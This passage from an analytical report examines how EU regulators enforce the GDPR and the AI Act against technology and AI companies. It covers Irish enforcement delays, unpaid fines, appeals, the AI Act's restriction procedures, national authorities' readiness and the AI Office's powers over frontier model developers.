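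| Network blocking | Italy's reported request about DeepSeek | Unclear | Software that hides a user's location |
| Business customers | Dutch warning about Clearview | Makes local use risky | Sales to customers elsewhere |
| Payment services | None known | None | Free products, foreign accounts |
| Hosting companies | None known | None | Servers outside the regulator's reach |

South Korea's pause does not belong in this table because DeepSeek agreed to it. Without it, there is no case here in which pressure on another company is known to have changed what an uncooperative provider did.

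Warning business customers has the firmest legal basis, because the customer is in the country and breaks the law itself. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach* reports that the Dutch authority told organisations that using Clearview was illegal. Sweden's authority had already fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using it. But Clearview says it has no customers in the Union, so it loses little from such warnings. Its European victims are the people in the photographs, which it can keep collecting from the United States. Blocking its website in Europe would not help them either.

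These measures work best against a company that earns money from European users. Cutting off card payments would hurt a service like Replika if it sold subscriptions, but would not affect a free chatbot. A bank or hosting company would probably also want a court order before dropping a customer, and getting one takes time.

### Whether an office makes enforcement easier

Staying out of the Union has cost Clearview nothing in Europe, though on paper it is the more expensive choice. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, the maximum available to them, for much the same conduct, whereas a company with a lead authority would normally have faced one decision and one fine. The authorities spent years producing similar findings one after another.

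If a company has an office in the Union, it is within a regulator's reach, but the other authorities can then act alone only in emergencies. Italy could issue its order against DeepSeek on the day it received the company's reply only because there was no lead authority.

The value of that speed depends on how much the provider wants the market. OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023 so that it could return to Italy, and DeepSeek accepted conditions in South Korea. Clearview, which had no European sales to protect, ignored the regulators. Most frontier providers sell subscriptions and business services in Europe, so separate national orders can put pressure on them even before they open an office there. The pressure is much weaker on a developer that earns little in Europe and publishes its weights, because it would lose little revenue and Europeans could still use the model.

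## Forum shopping and delay in the enforcement record

Most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, and critics of the one-stop-shop often say they chose it because its regulator is lenient and slow. There is strong evidence that the regulator is slow, but the evidence that it is lenient is mixed and mostly dates from before 2024. There is little evidence that companies chose Ireland because of its regulator.

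### Why companies are in Ireland

The best proof of forum shopping would be a company's internal papers on where to put its European office. A pattern of companies leaving strict authorities for mild ones would also be good evidence. The public evidence about Ireland is more circumstantial, and much of it points to tax. Even though Rudl (2026) is a severe critic of the Irish regulator, he puts tax first in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, writing that Ireland attracted foreign companies with low corporate taxes and, in some cases, unlawful state aid worth billions.

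Timing also counts against the claim, at least for the older companies. The GDPR's one-stop-shop has existed only since 2018, and Google and Facebook were in Dublin years earlier, so they cannot have gone there to choose a lead authority under it. *El papel de la Data Protection Commission de Irlanda* (Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste, 2025) describes the Irish authority as a fairly modest body until the technology companies' arrival brought it to prominence. The companies may still have liked the light supervision, since the authority could impose few penalties at the time.

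When OpenAI came to Dublin in 2023, it knew which regulator it would get. But Dublin also offered an English-speaking workforce and many lawyers and managers who had already worked for American technology companies. A company that cared only about these things would have made the same choice, so the choice is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive.

Amazon has its European base in Luxembourg, another small country with a reputation for low corporate taxes. In 2021 Luxembourg's authority fined it €746 million, a record at the time, so if Amazon chose the country expecting a lenient regulator, it was wrong.

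Meta has stayed in Dublin despite more than €2.8 billion in Irish fines, but it has paid only €17 million of that sum, so its staying is weak evidence that the regulator was never part of Ireland's appeal.

Ireland's dependence on these companies may matter more than why they came. Rudl reports that three companies, presumably Apple, Microsoft and the drug maker Eli Lilly, pay almost half of the country's corporation tax. This gives the government, which funds the regulator, a reason to prefer a cautious one. The GDPR requires the regulator to be independent, and the tax figures are evidence of a conflict of interest but don't show that the government interfered in any particular case.

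### Whether Ireland is lenient

An authority is lenient if it reaches milder conclusions than others would on the same facts. The disputes before the Board are the best test of this, because other authorities judged Irish draft decisions in them. The Board repeatedly ordered tougher measures, which Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste treat as a sign of weakness in the one-stop-shop. But the last of these disputes was in 2023, and Ireland's more recent cases look different.

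One case began in 2018, when a man complained that Facebook would not give him his personal data from an internal data warehouse called Hive. In October 2025 the Irish authority sent Meta a preliminary draft decision that proposed fines of up to €430 million and an order affecting how Meta answers such requests in general. Meta objected that the authority had turned one person's complaint into an investigation covering all of Europe. The High Court rejected this argument in May 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails*, 2026). The authority could easily have limited the case to one man's data if it had wanted to spare Meta.

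Complaint outcomes are harder to interpret. The Irish authority closed 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, according to its annual report. It settled 163 of them (78%) and issued formal decisions in six. Settlement can suit the complainant, though critics see the high rate as softness. The most common complaint to the authority, 42% of the total, is about access to personal data, and someone who wants a copy of their data usually gains more from receiving it than from a ruling two years later. Settlement is a poor outcome when the complaint raises a question that affects many people, such as whether a company may train a model on people's posts.

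The authority issued seven cross-border decisions in 2025, including its €530 million fine against TikTok. Four others ended in reprimands, one with an order to rewrite unclear policies, and two found no breach. The reprimands concerned small matters, such as Yahoo's explanation of when it deletes unused email accounts. Only a comparison with similar decisions from other countries could show that these outcomes were mild.

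The authority also often talks to companies outside formal cases, and counted 498 supervision contacts with the multinational technology sector in 2025. Rudl cites years of accusations that it delays cases, decides them in the industry's favour and makes secret arrangements with companies. Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste offer a less sinister explanation. Before 2018 the authority could investigate but not impose heavy penalties, so it had to rely on methods such as friendly settlement. After decades of working this way, it may have kept the habit even once it gained the power to fine.

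noyb tried to prove part of the case against the regulator in court. It sued the Irish authority for allegedly ignoring several issues in its complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In January 2025 it withdrew the case and agreed to pay part of the authority's costs. Less than two weeks later, the General Court upheld the Board's order that Ireland investigate noyb's complaints further, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that the criticism was wrong.

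### How long Irish cases take

The Data Protection Commission lists its fines in *Fines*, with an inquiry number for most of them. The numbers appear to contain the year and month each case began. For example, the WhatsApp inquiry that Ireland opened in December 2018 is IN-18-12-2. If they do, the time from opening to decision can be calculated for 29 of the 35 listed cases.

| Who was fined | Cases | Shortest | Median | Longest |
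|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 10 | 19 months | 36.5 months | 74 months |
| Irish public bodies, banks and other organisations | 19 | 5 months | 22 months | 77 months |

The table understates the delay because it leaves out cases that are still open. It also leaves out the €403 million Google decision of September 2026, which came after the list's last update. The inquiry that led to that decision opened in 2020, after consumer organisations complained in 2018. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, welcomed the decision but said that acting late can do as much harm as not acting at all.

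The median technology case took about 14 months longer than the median domestic one. The extra steps in cross-border cases could account for most of that difference, since consultation and dispute resolution added eight to fifteen months in the three large Meta cases. Investigating a global company is also likely to be more complicated than investigating a credit union.

The longest case in the table was against the University of Limerick, which the authority fined €98,000 over hacked staff email accounts. In October 2019, the authority began investigating another domestic case, a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It finished its inquiry reports in March 2021 but did not send the health service a draft decision until December 2025, almost five years later. The draft did not need any foreign authority's agreement, and the delay did not benefit any technology company.

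These cases make it hard to explain the delays as favours to Silicon Valley. A staff shortage is a better explanation, although technology cases may have occupied people who would otherwise have dealt with hospitals and universities.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 295 staff and a budget of €29.12 million in 2025, about €1 million more than the year before. New cases rose by 45% to 16,160. The commission said many people now use AI to write their complaints, making the paperwork longer and more complex. Other European regulators sent it 1,015 formal requests for assistance. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) links to an earlier report that the commission had asked for €10 million more to hire staff.

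The backlog is growing in some areas. In 2025 the authority received 315 valid cross-border complaints as lead authority, 107 more than it closed. At the end of the year it had 53 cross-border inquiries open and had issued seven cross-border decisions. It had also issued 88 provisional decisions in cross-border cases, so the number of final decisions may rise soon. But some of the largest inquiries are recent. In February 2026 it had five large investigations open into X alone, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

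Companies also add to the delay. Meta's challenge to the Hive draft held up the authority for about five months. TikTok told the authority throughout one inquiry that it did not store Europeans' data on servers in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there. The authority had to open a second inquiry into the storage because its first decision covered only remote access by staff in China.

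More staff would shorten investigations, but would not do much about these challenges or about the years that follow a decision.

### Where the fines go

*Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026 and received barely €20 million. That is less than 0.5% of the total. The Irish authority's list, last updated in April 2026, shows who has paid.

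| Status in April 2026 | Fines | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies, under appeal | 11 | €4,017.5 million |
| Government department, listed as under appeal | 1 | €0.55 million |
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | 2 | €0.13 million |

Most organisations on the list have paid. Slane Credit Union paid €5,000, the child protection agency Tusla paid three fines, and Bank of Ireland paid two. Technology companies have paid only two fines, €450,000 by Twitter and €17 million by Meta. Every fine above €17 million is under appeal.

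In Ireland, an organisation doesn't have to pay a data protection fine until a court confirms it. The authority must ask the Circuit Court for confirmation even if the organisation accepts the decision. Confirmation took six months for a €125,000 fine against a Dublin education board, although nobody opposed it. The authority then sends a payment notice, and the organisation has 28 days to pay. The money goes to the Irish state, so the regulator gains nothing from larger fines.

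The authority cannot collect a fine until any appeal by the company ends, which is the reason it gave when The Irish Times asked about the unpaid billions in January 2026. Unlike Clearview, which ignored its European fines, Meta and TikTok have appealed, and their Irish subsidiaries would have to pay if they lost.

The appeals have moved slowly. Meta persuaded the High Court to pause one until the EU courts had decided WhatsApp's case against the Board. The Court of Appeal overturned the pause in May 2025, holding that judges should use such pauses sparingly. LinkedIn's appeal against a €310 million fine raised four preliminary questions, including how closely a court should review the authority's decision and whether a company may introduce new evidence. The High Court heard arguments in December 2025 but had not ruled by the end of the year, so more than seven years after the GDPR took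 effect, the Irish courts had still not settled what kind of appeal a fined company is entitled to.

Later appeals should go faster once the courts have answered these questions, but companies will still have an incentive to appeal. A company that owes €400 million and can earn 5% a year on the money gains €20 million from each year of delay, enough to cover substantial legal fees. In OpenAI's case, the Court of Rome reduced the risk of non-payment by requiring a guarantee for the full fine while it considered the challenge. The Irish rule, as the authority describes it, has no such condition. Charging interest on unpaid fines would remove much of the benefit of waiting.

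Google challenged its €403 million penalty in court within two months, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). The penalty consists of eight fines, one for each breach the authority found, so the court may uphold some and cancel others.

Centralized enforcement can also lead to long appeals. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law centrally, fined Google in 2018 for using its Android operating system to block rivals. The EU's top court dismissed Google's final appeal in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *EU top court dismisses Google fight against record €4.1bn EU antitrust fine* (2026). The case spent eight years in the courts even though no national authority had to agree to the decision.

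### Amazon's annulled fine

Luxembourg's case against Amazon, which went through a long appeal, began with a complaint in France about advertising based on people's interests. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, opened its investigation as lead authority in 2019 and imposed a €746 million fine in 2021, according to the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam. The CNPD had found that Amazon could not rely on "legitimate interest" to use personal data for this advertising.

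A lower court dismissed Amazon's appeal on 18 March 2025. On 12 March 2026, the higher Administrative Court broadly agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found two shortcomings in the authority's decision. Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) reports that the authority had not carried out its analysis properly and had to reassess the case. In August 2026, the authority was preparing a new decision with the other 26 EU authorities, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). Amazon can presumably challenge that decision too.

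Luxembourg's authority took about two years to decide the case, less time than Ireland took in most of its large ones, but the decision still failed in court. One case is not enough to conclude that the authority moved too fast, but enforcement can take longer overall when a court annuls a quick decision than when it upholds a slower one.

In its statement on the judgment, the CNPD (2026) presented the result as a success, saying that Amazon had brought its data processing into line with the law and that the court had confirmed the authority's main findings. The CNPD had good reason to stress this after losing its record fine, but the point is fair. The 2021 decision also contained an order, and if the CNPD is right, Amazon's customers still got what that order was meant to achieve.

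### What a distant fine is worth

A company deciding whether to take a legal risk will care about how likely it is to be fined and how soon it would have to pay. A simple formula puts these together:

Present expected cost = p × s × F / (1 + r)^T

Here p is the chance that an authority imposes a fine, s is the chance that the fine survives appeal, and F is the amount of the fine. T is the number of years from the company's choice to its payment, and r is the yearly discount rate, which reflects what the company could earn with the money in the meantime.

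Suppose a company faces a hypothetical fine of €100 million. The chance of a decision is 50%, the chance that it survives is 60%, the annual discount rate is 10% and payment comes after six years. The chances reduce the expected fine to €30 million, and the delay reduces its present value to about €17 million. If the practice would earn €20 million in today's money, the fine alone will not deter the company.

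| Hypothetical case, with F = €100 million, p = 0.5 and r = 10% | s | T | Present expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and fragile decision | 0.6 | 6 years | €17 million |
| Faster decision | 0.6 | 2 years | €25 million |
| Sturdier decision | 0.9 | 6 years | €25 million |
| Faster and sturdier decision | 0.9 | 2 years | €37 million |

With these numbers, cutting four years from the process raises the company's expected cost about as much as increasing the fine's chance of surviving an appeal from 60% to 90%. Doing both more than doubles the expected cost. To get the same effect by raising the fine alone, the authority would have to set it at about €220 million, which would give the company more reason to appeal.

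The Google case illustrates how delay reduces the value of a fine. Even if Google had paid the full €403 million at the end of 2026, the payment would, at a 10% discount rate, have been worth only about €180 million in May 2018, when the conduct began. Google's appeal delays payment further.

The formula leaves out several losses that may matter more to a company than the fine. The company incurs legal fees, loses management time and suffers damage to its reputation well before it pays the fine, and business customers may avoid a provider that is under investigation. An order to stop a practice can cost far more than a fine. TikTok told the Irish High Court that obeying the order to suspend its data transfers to China would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, several times its €530 million fine.

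But companies can delay orders too. In November 2025 the court suspended the order against TikTok's transfers until the appeal, although the Irish authority argued that continuing them would put people's rights at risk. The court required TikTok to tell its users more about the transfers and to try to have the appeal heard quickly. In December the Supreme Court agreed to hear the authority's challenge to the suspension. An order therefore deters a company only if the company expects the courts to let it take effect.

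The formula also assumes that the company calculates like an investor. A manager who expects to leave before the fine arrives may ignore it. A company worried about its public image may comply even if the expected fine is tiny.

### When the model has changed before the decision

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, at intervals of roughly 14 and 15 months. By 2026 leading developers were releasing new versions every few months. A technology case that takes the Irish median of three years would have outlasted both of those earlier intervals combined, and the Google location inquiry took longer than ChatGPT has existed. If a provider releases a new model every six months, a three-year case spans six releases.

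In April 2025, Ireland opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok. At the median pace, a decision would come in spring 2028, four years after the training began. The EU's new procedural deadlines do not apply because the inquiry predates them.

A decision that late can be useful if the company is still doing what the authority objects to. A new model often relies on the same kind of training data as the one before, so a ruling that X had no right to use public posts would affect whichever model X was training in 2028. Google has six months to change how it handles location data, although the authority examined only the period up to February 2020.

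A late decision can also settle a legal question for other companies. If an authority ruled that developers must offer people a working way to object before training begins, the ruling would still matter after the model in the case had disappeared, as long as it described the duty in general terms. An order to repair one version's age check becomes useless when the company withdraws that version, but an order to check ages properly in any chatbot the company offers in Europe remains useful. Regulators therefore have a practical reason to frame their orders around the provider's conduct, even when they are investigating a single model.

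A late decision does little to limit harm that happens only once, such as when a faulty model helps attackers break into hospital computers before the provider replaces it. The decision can still punish the provider and perhaps deter others.

How much such a decision deters a provider depends on what the provider expected when it released the model. A fine it thought unlikely and many years away would have given it little reason to delay the release for more testing. Launching early brings a competitive advantage within weeks, and some of that advantage is permanent because users who have settled on one chatbot may not switch.

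## National authorities under the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, a slow lead authority can hold up a case for the whole Union. The AI Act gives no national authority that role. If a market surveillance authority finds that an AI system breaks the Act and the company does not fix it, the authority can restrict the system in its own country. Every other EU country must then restrict it too, unless another authority or the Commission objects in time. But this process depends on one authority acting first, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 countries had a contact point on the Commission's list.

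### Which systems national authorities supervise

The AI Office alone supervises AI systems built by the developer of their underlying model or by another company in the same corporate group. Under Article 75, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it also has sole charge of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise nearly all other systems.

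Without the words about corporate groups, a frontier provider could have put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another, then argued that the two had different providers.

National authorities also keep some systems whose developer built the underlying model.

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A frontier provider's own chatbot | AI Office |
| An assistant built into a very large social network by the network's owner | AI Office |
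| A German firm's recruitment tool, built on an American company's model | National authority |
| An employer's use of a frontier provider's chatbot to rank applicants | National authority |
| A medical device made by the developer of its model | National authority |
| A safety system for a power grid made by the developer of its model | National authority |
| A bank's own system for judging borrowers | National financial supervisor, as a rule |

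National authorities supervise some of the uses where failure would be most dangerous. If a frontier provider sold a safety system for power grids, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the system.

A company can still influence who supervises it through its choice of model, though not through where it is based. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model comes under the AI Office, while a competitor that rents a model from OpenAI comes under national authorities. Few firms would train a model just to get a friendlier supervisor, because training costs far more than that is likely to be worth.

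When the AI Office is in charge, a national authority can't act first under the AI Act, as Italy did against ChatGPT under the GDPR. It has to send the Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and identifies the rules it suspects the company of breaking. The Office has four months to answer and must take "utmost account" of the request, but may decline it. Data protection authorities keep their own powers in the meantime. The detailed rules for the Office's proceedings against AI systems were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, commented on them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

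A company's location still affects which national authorities receive information about serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office report these incidents to the Office, which passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is located. If the company is based in Dublin, the Office informs an Irish authority, but Article 75 does not require it to send the same report to the other 26 countries.

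### High-risk rules from December 2027

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Their developers must, for example, manage risks, check training data for bias and keep technical documentation.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. According to its recitals, this was because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties. Some governments had missed the deadline for setting them up.

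If a high-risk system reaches the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Selling a single unit before that date also exempts later copies of the same model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, although its developer would probably lose the exemption by replacing the underlying AI model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

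Until December 2027, national authorities mainly enforce the Act's bans and its transparency duties. The bans cover, for example, most software that infers employees' emotions from their voices. Since 2 December 2026, they have also covered AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The transparency duties require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.

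### How one country's restriction spreads

Suppose the German firm launches a new recruitment tool in January 2028 and employers across the EU start using it. Belgium's authority hears that the tool marks down women who have taken maternity leave. The European Commission's published text of Article 79 requires the authority to evaluate the tool if it has sufficient reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Because equal treatment is at stake, the authority must also involve the Belgian body that enforces equality law. The article sets no deadline for the evaluation.

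On 6 March 2028 the authority concludes that the tool breaks the high-risk rules and orders the firm to correct it within 15 working days, by 27 March. The authority also informs the Commission and the other countries, since the fault is not limited to Belgium. The firm must make the correction everywhere it sells the tool in the Union.

If the firm does not comply, the authority must restrict the tool on the Belgian market and can withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall can disable it for existing ones, according to the definitions in law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

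The authority then notifies the Commission and the other countries, which receive the notice on 3 April. The notice describes the tool, its supply chain, the risk, the restriction and the firm's arguments. It must also state the type of breach. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists four types: a banned practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a breach of the transparency duties, and a flaw in the technical standards that systems can follow to show compliance.

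The other authorities and the Commission have until 3 July to object. If none objects, the Act treats the Belgian measure as justified, and every authority must restrict the tool in its own country without undue delay.

If Germany's authority objects, the Commission settles the dispute under Article 81 (also in the European Commission's edition). It consults Belgium and the firm, and must decide by 3 October. If it finds Belgium's restriction justified, all 27 countries must restrict the tool. Otherwise, Belgium must lift its restriction.

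| Step | Ordinary breach | Banned practice |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Others object | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
| Commission decides, if there is an objection | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

The Omnibus did not amend Article 79 or Article 81, so these deadlines still apply. The Commission's period also starts with Belgium's notification, so an objection made on the last day allowed leaves the Commission only half its time.

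A Belgian restriction has no fixed expiry date, unlike the three-month measures under the GDPR's urgency procedure. It can stay in place while the authorities argue, unless a court suspends it. If a product's safety law already has an equivalent procedure, authorities use that one instead.

### Whether this prevents forum shopping

Under the AI Act, Belgium can act first and without German consent, whereas under the one-stop-shop it would have had to wait for a draft decision from Germany's authority or prove urgency.

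Under the GDPR, a product usually stays on the market if the lead authority does nothing, whereas under the AI Act a Belgian restriction spreads to the whole Union if the other 26 countries and the Commission do nothing. A favourable finding does not spread in this way, so Belgium could still restrict the tool even if Germany had examined it and found no fault. The strictest authority therefore tends to set the standard until the Commission overrules it, and a company gains little protection from settling in a lenient country.

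The number of authorities able to act could greatly affect the chance of enforcement. Suppose each authority has a 5% chance of acting against a faulty system. If only one authority may act, the chance of action is 5%. If 27 authorities decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. If only eight of the 27 are able to act, the chance is about 34%.

Real authorities do not decide independently. An evaluation takes money and specialists, and the country that pays for it also protects the other 26, so each authority has a reason to wait for another to act. They may also miss the same fault because they lack the same expertise. The advantage over a single lead authority is therefore probably smaller than these numbers imply, and there is no advantage if every authority waits.

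A home authority that wants to protect a local company can still object. Unlike the GDPR, Article 79 does not require the objection to be "relevant and reasoned", and one objection is enough to stop the restriction from spreading automatically. But an objection delays the outcome by at most about three months if the Commission keeps to its deadline. In the large Meta cases under the GDPR, the other authorities waited about two years or longer for the Irish authority's draft decision.

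Fines are less well coordinated than restrictions, because Article 79 extends restrictions to other countries but not penalties. Each country writes its own penalty rules within the Act's limits, and these may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. One country could fine the German firm millions of euros while another only warned it for the same fault. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that decentralisation could lead to uneven enforcement. A company that can withstand losing a product may care more about these differences than about which country restricts it first.

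### Finding out what is inside the model

A national authority can demand access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data its developer used to train and test it, including remote access if appropriate. *Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows access to source code only if the authority needs the code to assess the system and has exhausted other tests and checks or found them insufficient.

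Even full access to the German firm might not show why the tool marks down mothers, because the cause could lie in the American company's model, which the firm rents and cannot inspect. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. The Belgian authority could therefore start by asking the firm for what the firm received under that agreement.

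If the authority still can't finish its investigation, Article 75 lets it send the AI Office a reasoned request for the information it lacks. The Office then enforces access to that information and must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This lets a small authority use the Office's power over a company that might ignore the authority's own request.

The procedure has limits, though. The authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. The AI Office then decides what is relevant, so Belgium would not know what the Office had left out. If the model's developer resisted, the Office might have little to hand over after 30 days. The procedure also covers only high-risk systems, so an authority investigating a chatbot for a missing label could not use it.

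If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that a general-purpose AI system breaks the rules, and the system can be used directly for a high-risk purpose, they must evaluate it with the AI Office and inform the AI Board.

The AI Board has one representative from each country. It helps authorities share expertise and offers guidance, but unlike the European Data Protection Board, it cannot settle a dispute or order an authority to investigate. The Commission alone decides disputes under Article 81, which avoids having to assemble a majority but gives the other countries less control over the result.

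Authorities and the Commission can also propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in at least two countries, and the AI Office helps coordinate them. A joint investigation would let Belgium share the cost of examining recruitment tools with countries like France and the Netherlands, which would weaken the incentive to wait for others to act. But Article 74 does not oblige any authority to propose or join one.

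Authorities without enough specialists can seek advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. Member states may have to pay for the advice.

### Which countries are ready

Countries had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that, days before the deadline, the Commission was pressing them to prepare and had sent them a template for judging whether their authorities had adequate resources. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the designations, found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

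Marcelin reports eight contact points in March 2026. The European Commission's official list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, also has eight names, but marks three as awaiting a final national decision.

| Country | Single contact point | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Listed |
| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Listed |
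| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Listed |
| Latvia | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Listed |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Listed |
| Luxembourg | Data protection authority | Pending |
| Slovenia | Communications agency | Pending |
| Spain | Artificial intelligence supervision agency | Pending |

The October 2025 text of *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that countries mostly relied on existing institutions. Some gave their data protection authorities a role, while others excluded them and so lost most of the experience with cross-border cases that this kind of enforcement needs. A consumer agency and a cybersecurity agency will probably notice different faults in the same product. Ireland's contact point is a government minister whose department also works to attract foreign companies, which is in tension with the Act's requirement that authorities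 be independent and impartial.

A country with a blank entry on the Commission's list may still have acted. Germany's is blank, but TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the German states, has cleared a law that concentrates market surveillance at the Federal Network Agency. The association, whose members inspect and certify products, called for the agency to expand its capacity quickly. Denmark looked less prepared. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the country had not yet designated a national supervisor and had no national route for complaints.

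A missing contact point also affects cases that belong to the AI Office. Under Article 75, national authorities must send their requests through the contact point, so a country without one may struggle to ask the Office to investigate a frontier provider's chatbot.

The Commission can take a country to court for failing to designate an authority. Under another digital law, the Data Governance Act, it has taken the first formal step towards court action by sending letters to 18 countries that had not appointed a coordinator (Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds 18 Member States*). Such proceedings can force a government to name an authority but can't easily make it hire good engineers.

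Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 national responsibilities, including 55 kinds of enforcement activity. It is unclear how many specialists the national authorities employ. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Most smaller countries would struggle to recruit a team of that size, which makes joint investigations and the scientific panel more important to them.

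It is also unclear whether any national authority has opened a case under Article 79. Before December 2027, such a case would normally have to involve a banned practice or a breach of the transparency duties. For a banned practice, the other countries would have only 30 days to object. A country without a working authority would probably let that time pass without examining the evidence. It would then have to restrict the system on its own market, but would have no working authority to carry out the restriction.

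## The AI Office and the developers of frontier models

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission has entrusted this work to its AI Office. A country therefore cannot delay a case against a frontier provider under the Act by failing to appoint an authority. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, test models, order changes and remove a model from the EU market. By early December it had publicly used only its power to demand information.

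### Why models have a single supervisor

EU lawmakers at first wanted the AI Act to cover only applications of AI. They added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT launched in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*).

National inspectors can check a recruitment tool against local hiring practices, but a language model is the same in every member state. If each country supervised models itself, all 27 authorities would need staff who could test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and developers would answer the same questions 27 times. A lead authority, as under the GDPR, would have avoided this repetition, but companies could again have chosen their regulator. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed data protection cases.

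Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data, with exceptions for some openly published models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

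### From a question to a recall

| Power | When the Office can use it | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | To check whether a developer complies | Documents, test results, answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | If necessary and appropriate | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
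| Fines (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose the Office suspects that a newly released model helps people break into hospital networks. It asks the developer for its test results. If the developer sends only a two-page summary, the Office can consult the AI Board and appoint independent experts to test the model. If they find a serious risk, the Office can order the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards or, if necessary, stop offering it in the Union.

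Article 94 gives the developer the procedural rights that companies have under EU product safety law. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the Office issues an order, but the Office can skip this step in an emergency. An order under Article 93 covers the whole Union and has no three-month limit, so on paper it is much stronger than a measure under the GDPR's urgency procedure.

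The Office can also settle cases. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can promise to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law. Ireland's data protection cases against AI companies often ended in a similar way, but a binding Commission decision would be firmer than a promise reported in a regulator's press statement.

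The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for a large developer and €15 million for one with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 puts both under the 3% ceiling. A lower ceiling would have been a serious weakness, because a developer with bad test results could have saved money by hiding them.

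Under Article 90, the scientific panel can prompt the Office to act by sending a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert allows the Office to use its powers but does not oblige it to. It is unclear whether the panel has sent any alerts. The panel's members serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work in academia, according to the European Commission. They publish declarations of interest.

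Others can also bring information to the Office. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The whistleblower tool could matter most for models still in development, because hardly anyone outside the company knows what those models do.

### The Code of Practice, older models and representatives

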